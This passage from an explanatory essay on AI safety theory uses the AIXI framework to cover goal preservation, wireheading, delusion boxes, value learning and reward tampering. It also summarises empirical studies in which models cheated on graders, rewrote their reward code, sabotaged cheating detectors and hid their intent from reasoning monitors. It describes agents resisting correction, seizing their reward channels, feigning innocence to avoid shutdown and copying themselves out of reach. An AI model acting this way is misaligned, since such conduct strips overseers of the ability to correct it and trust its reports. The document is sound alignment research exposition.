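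Inaccurate knowledge does less harm. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. The agent keeps doing what is best by its slightly mistaken utility function and has no reason to make that function worse. Both figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would deteriorate so quickly. But every real system makes optimisation errors, so we can't rely on the third theorem for real systems over long periods.

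Even a perfect realistic agent can be a problem for its designers, because it protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the designers mistakenly rewarded a chess agent for capturing pieces and now want to reward it for winning. The correction would lead to fewer captures, which the agent's current utility function rates as worse, so the agent has the same reason to prevent the correction as it has to avoid setting its utility to 1. Everitt and colleagues say the agent will resist, but they don't prove it, since in their model only the agent can change its utility function. Still, it follows naturally if the agent can foresee the correction and has some way to stop it.

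The same reasoning applies to value learning, in which the agent learns the right utility function from experience. If learning gradually replaces the first utility function with others, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because it judges the later functions by the first. It may also remove any exploration method that lowers its expected utility. Even an agent that doesn't resist correction could lose the ability to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes that improve an agent's performance can also enlarge the range of models it might adopt. If that range grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer determine how the agent behaves in new situations.

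### An agent outside its world

AIXI resembles the ignorant agent. When it plans, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later branch of the tree, and so that it will still be AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it treats itself as separate from the world it acts on. They repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A real machine differs because the laws of physics govern its computations too.

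This is a serious objection to using AIXI to study self-modification. Everitt and colleagues' model only partly answers it, since it adds a separate set of self-modifying choices to an agent that otherwise still stands outside its environment. Tětek and colleagues point out that once the agent is part of the world, there is no sharp boundary between it and everything else, so it is no longer clear what counts as a self-modification.

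Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, which is to have the universal distribution predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. They call the result joint AIXI. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. However, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, if its probabilities are rescaled at every step to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure itself, and they think the positive result is unlikely to extend to random environments.

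Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Because reflective AIXI can use the same oracle, those hypotheses include agents like itself. It is also easier to approximate than AIXI, since some reflective oracles are limit computable. But it still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. They also consider a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that goes much further and treats the agent as only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. In their view, this proposal seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

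In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues replace the environment with a universe that includes the agent. Their agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that considers its choice independent of its twin's will defect, while one that expects its twin to choose as it does will cooperate. This work makes progress on how agents can predict one another, but it leaves aside the case in which the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy. The theory still lacks an account of how an agent inside the world should reason about rewriting itself.

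### Missing probability as death

An agent can also cease to exist, which AIXI's mathematics can represent with probabilities that sum to less than 1. Suppose the next percept must be 0 or 1, and M gives each a probability of 0.4. The remaining 0.2 belongs to programs that produce no further output.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at this step in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A policy chooses an action only after receiving a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The usual way to represent death in a Markov decision process is to add a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the missing probability has the same effect on AIXI's choices as a death state where the reward is always 0.

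Because death has value 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent prefers to live. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 0.5 per step while alive. Living is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and dying is worth 0, so it prefers to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, while dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, in this case 10. The preference reverses here because the subtraction doesn't apply to the steps after death. If the designers had included an explicit death state and lowered its reward to −1 too, dying would be worth −10 and the agent would still prefer to live.

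Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, avoids any action certain to kill it at once, as long as it has an alternative with positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A self-preserving agent may still take risks. In the example with positive rewards, an action that gives a reward of 1 per step but carries a 1 per cent chance of death each time has a value of about 9.1, so the agent would choose it over a safe life with a value of 5.

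Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could be a safety device. A suicidal agent that became competent enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further, and its designers wouldn't have to specify a danger threshold in advance. But Everitt and Hutter note that the agent would have no reason to limit the damage it did to others in the process. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that giving it a safe way to end itself would be a significant design challenge.

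AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death from experience. This experience is misleading because it only ever includes survival. Suppose the true environment carries a 10 per cent chance of death at every step, and the agent initially considers it as likely as a safe environment that is otherwise identical. The probability of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, in the risky environment and 1 in the safe one. If the agent survives those steps, its belief in the risky environment falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows goes to zero, however great the real danger.

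AIXI need not conclude that it is immortal, though. If one action is safe and another leads over a cliff, it will always take the safe one. It never jumps, so it gets no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping would kill it.

All these results depend on interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter question this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may simply have failed as a predictor. They find it just as natural to treat the missing 0.2 as ignorance about the next percept. The probability of a 0 could then be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and M gives no reason to prefer one figure over another.

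An agent with such beliefs needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, which values each policy by the least favourable probabilities consistent with M. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case after a program falls silent is a reward of 0 for ever, so the agent behaves as it would under the death reading. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst case is −1 for ever, which is worth −10 when γ = 0.9. A life worth −5 is better than that, so the agent no longer seeks out silence.

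Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An alternative is to rescale M's probabilities to add up to 1, which turns 0.4 and 0.4 into 0.5 and 0.5 and leaves no missing probability to interpret. They think there might be a philosophically justified way to rescale, but they don't have one.

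## Counterfeit reward and the difficulty of specifying values

An agent can defeat its designers' purpose without changing its utility function by taking control of its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter call this counterfeiting reward, and many researchers call it wireheading. A wireheading agent changes its percepts, unlike the hedonistic agent of the last section, which changed its goal.

### Why an agent would seize its reward

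By definition, AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of a percept, and maximises it. Everitt and Hutter imagine designers who decide the reward every minute and send it to a robot through a network cable. The agent maximises the number that arrives, and its definition of value doesn't include the satisfaction that the number is supposed to measure.

The next premise, that a capable agent can take control of its percepts, is a claim about the world. AIXI's framework doesn't rule this out, since it treats actions that tamper with the cable carrying those percepts like any other input to the environment.

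The agent will therefore take control of the cable if it expects more reward that way than from honest work. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step and control would earn 1. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 50 and control is worth 100. If a failed attempt means no reward ever again, the agent will try once it thinks its chance of success is above one half. It would also go 20 steps without reward to gain certain control, since that plan is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82. A less patient agent with γ = 0.9 would go on working, since the same plan is worth about 1.2 and honest work is worth 5.

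Everitt and Hutter think this is much harder to prevent than a change of goal. Omohundro argues that an agent protects its goal because it judges any new goal by the old one. But when the goal is reward itself, seizing the signal counts as success. Securing the sensors and the cable helps somewhat, but Everitt and Hutter call such safety "brittle" because it pits the agent's intelligence against the defences. An agent that got past them might act innocent to avoid being shut down, copy itself out of reach or, in the worst case, incapacitate its designers.

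Everitt and Hutter compare wireheading with drugs and contraception, which give people pleasure without the survival or reproduction that it evolved to promote. They also describe an experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, forgot to eat and sleep, and eventually starved to death. They cite Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), but no rat starved in that experiment. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes on Olds and Milner, the rats had about three hours of stimulation a day for two to four days and ate normally outside the test box. Olds and Milner then killed them to examine their brains. The stimulation still had a strong effect on four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, which spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time responding when the lever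 delivered current and 6 to 21 per cent when it did not.

The story probably merges several experiments. Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* cites a 1956 article by Olds for rats that pressed for 24 hours without rest. An answer on Skeptics Stack Exchange traces the starvation to 1965 work by Routtenberg and Lindy, in which food and stimulation were available together for only a limited time each day. Rats that starved had spent that time at the lever. This still supports the analogy, but less dramatically than the chapter's version does.

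### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), put the problem into the AIXI framework. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take over its reward channel, according to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*.) One part of each action affects the environment, and the other is a program d that rewrites the next observation o, so the agent perceives d(o). At the start, d changes nothing.

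A reward-maximising agent sets d to report a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Ignoring it gives at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box gives the maximum reward. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

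Giving the agent a different goal doesn't necessarily help. If its goal is to observe a particular sequence, it uses the box to produce that sequence, and if its goal is to predict its observations correctly, it uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, avoids constant use of the box, because observations it wrote itself give it no information about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't fully prove them, and the last one concerns an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works.

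Everitt and Hutter also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a useless program that sets its own reward to 0. The best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because its reward is already at the maximum and only replacement can lower it.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis supervised by Hutter and Jan Leike, demonstrated wireheading in a program that runs in a web browser. An approximation of AIXI searches a grid maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, searches normally until the second tile comes within that range, then heads straight for it and does nothing useful afterwards. The agent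 evidently could predict the tile's effect before reaching it, so the demonstration shows what such an agent chooses once it has the option, but not that it would discover the option for itself.

### Curiosity or a utility function instead of reward

Everitt and Hutter consider three replacements for reward. One is to make the agent seek knowledge, for example with the utility function u(h) = −M(h), which makes it prefer histories that it considered improbable. They accept that such an agent would not wirehead, but they find it hard to make it useful for anything except scientific research. It can fail even at research, since Aslanides found that such agents got stuck at a source of random percepts because noise never becomes predictable. A version that valued changes in its beliefs rather than improbable percepts explored normally.

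Hibbard's utility agents care about the state of the world. Let B(s | a) be the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) its probability of then observing reward r. The two agents value an action differently:

- A reward maximiser uses Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, summed over states and rewards.
- A utility agent uses Σ B(s | a) · u(s), summed over states.

The observed reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) illustrate the difference with Robert Nozick's question of whether you would enter a machine that gave you the most pleasant delusions for the rest of your life. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not.

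A utility agent needs an accurate model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds to this concern by saying that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Writing the utility function u is a harder problem. Everitt and Hutter say that stating our goals formally and correctly seems next to impossible for any human. If the agent represents the world inside a neural network, its designers may not know which internal states represent a won game of chess.

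### Value learning and corrupted evidence

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn the utility function. It starts with a probability for each candidate function u, updates these probabilities from its history h, and maximises the expected utility Σ P(u | h) · u(h). In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers what people want from what they do. In one form of apprenticeship learning, the agent can ask a person what to do. Everitt and Hutter suggest that an agent might begin by reading the philosophical literature on ethics.

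The history now determines both what the agent should value and how well the world satisfies those values. An agent that can influence its percepts may therefore arrange to learn a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent with two candidate utility functions: u₁, with probability 2/3, gives −1 for losing, and u₂, with probability 1/3, gives +1. Both give 0 for a neutral result. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at 1, the evidence fits only u₂, which values losing at 1. The agent therefore prefers losing in this way to a neutral result, even though it initially assigned a higher probability to losing being bad.

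Stuart Armstrong's proposal, indifference, uses a compensating bonus so that an agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to its utility function. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 6 if it keeps its utility function u, and 4 by the standard of v if its designers switch it to v. If the switch happens, the agent gets a fixed bonus of 6 − 4 = 2, so it expects 6 either way. The bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so it will pursue v normally. However, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the means of correcting it in working order, and might damage them for some small advantage elsewhere.

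### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of reward while removing the motive to counterfeit it. In their model, a human or program with the true utility function u*, such as a chess referee, observes the state s and issues the reward u*(s). The agent sees only its sensor's reading, which may differ from u*(s) if the agent has tampered with the sensor. It treats the reading as evidence about u*.

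With this change alone, the agent still values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would. After seeing a reward r in state s, it keeps only the candidate utility functions for which u(s) = r, so the expected utility of s is r.

The remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. B(r | s) is its probability that the sensor will report r in state s. C(r | s) is its probability that the true utility of s is r, which it gets by adding the prior probabilities C(u) of all candidates with u(s) = r. If the sensor is honest, the two should agree. An action is permitted only if

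B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

In the chess example, jamming the sensor gives B(1 | s) = 1 but C(1 | s) = 1/3, so the agent may not do it. Losing with an unjammed sensor is permitted but is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

The general proof is short. Before acting, the agent's expected later belief in a candidate u, given that it reaches state s, is

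Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), summed over r,

where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. For a permitted action, B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel. What remains is C(u) times a sum equal to 1, which is C(u). The agent can't expect any permitted action to shift its beliefs about u* in a chosen direction, so it values actions as a utility agent would with its current beliefs. It can still learn from the reward it then receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge: the decision to look tells you nothing about the milk, but what you see does.

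The designers must supply beliefs B and C that agree wherever the sensor is accurate, but they don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading. At least one action must also pass the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The test misses some tampering. For example, an action that leaves the sensor stuck at 0 passes if its result is neutral, because both candidates give 0 there anyway. The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for later work.

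They tested the method in a toy model with 20 states, each pairing one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3.

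The constrained agent started with B and worked out C from it to high precision, using two states in which the sensor was certain to be honest. Under most settings, only states with honest sensors then passed the test, so the agent had to choose one of those. The experiment shows that the calculation works when there are few candidates and the designers can identify some states with honest sensors. It remained open whether they could identify such states for a realistic agent.

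### Tampering with the function or its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the main remedies in one framework. It represents the agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions through that thing to its reward. Finding such a path doesn't prove that the agent has that reason.

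One kind of tampering changes the reward function, the program that computes the reward. Everitt and Hutter's example is a grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
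|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses the current function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores future changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the true goal | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds |

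The second agent is the realistic agent of the last section. The third applies an idea that Orseau and Armstrong used to make agents indifferent to interruption, but this agent won't protect a good function from accidental change. The fourth depends on its designers to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the true goal. It may also go too far in seeking evidence, for example by forcibly interrogating the user.

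The other kind of tampering changes the information that the reward function receives, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. To address this, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea of calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The reward function must then match the way the agent represents those beliefs. If one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

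If the reward function is wrong, an agent may find a state that the function scores too highly and go there without tampering with the function or its input. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming, and their remedies for tampering don't solve it.

### Do trained systems want reward?

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne generalized the wireheading argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on what the camera sees. The agent can test them with a simple experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The paper produces a reward of 1, so the agent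 learns that controlling the camera's view is enough. It then has reason to use almost unlimited resources to make sure nobody interferes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne acknowledge that their assumptions are contestable, including that the agent plans rationally about what to learn. Wyeth and Hutter cite their paper when they argue for extending AIXI to utility functions other than reward.

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the premise that trained agents want reward. Turner points out that in common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting litter in a bin develops habits of noticing and picking up litter. It may understand that a button delivers its reward, but it need not want to press the button if training has never strengthened thoughts of doing so.

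This is a good objection to treating every trained network as a small AIXI. It doesn't affect the argument about AIXI, which calculates expected reward explicitly, and it is weaker for systems that plan with a learned model of reward. It also depends on the system not stumbling on a way to cheat during training, because training will strengthen any cheating that gets rewarded.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. This was tampering in the strict sense, though it was rare and the setting was artificial.

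Most of the recent evidence concerns the exploitation of flawed tests. In June 2025, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. Asked to speed up a program, o3 found the correct answer the grader had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to measure the time accurately, which is closer to tampering with the input. Exploiting a flawed test and tampering with the input are hard to tell apart when the grader runs on the same computer as the model's code.

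Learning to cheat on tests can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real ones. Once it had learned to cheat, it tried in 12 per cent of trials to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although it still cheated.

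In "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026), Google reported that its model had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training. Penalties can lead a model to hide such behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it meant to cheat. Under strong pressure, it learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. Google described a similar result from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes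 in its reasoning.
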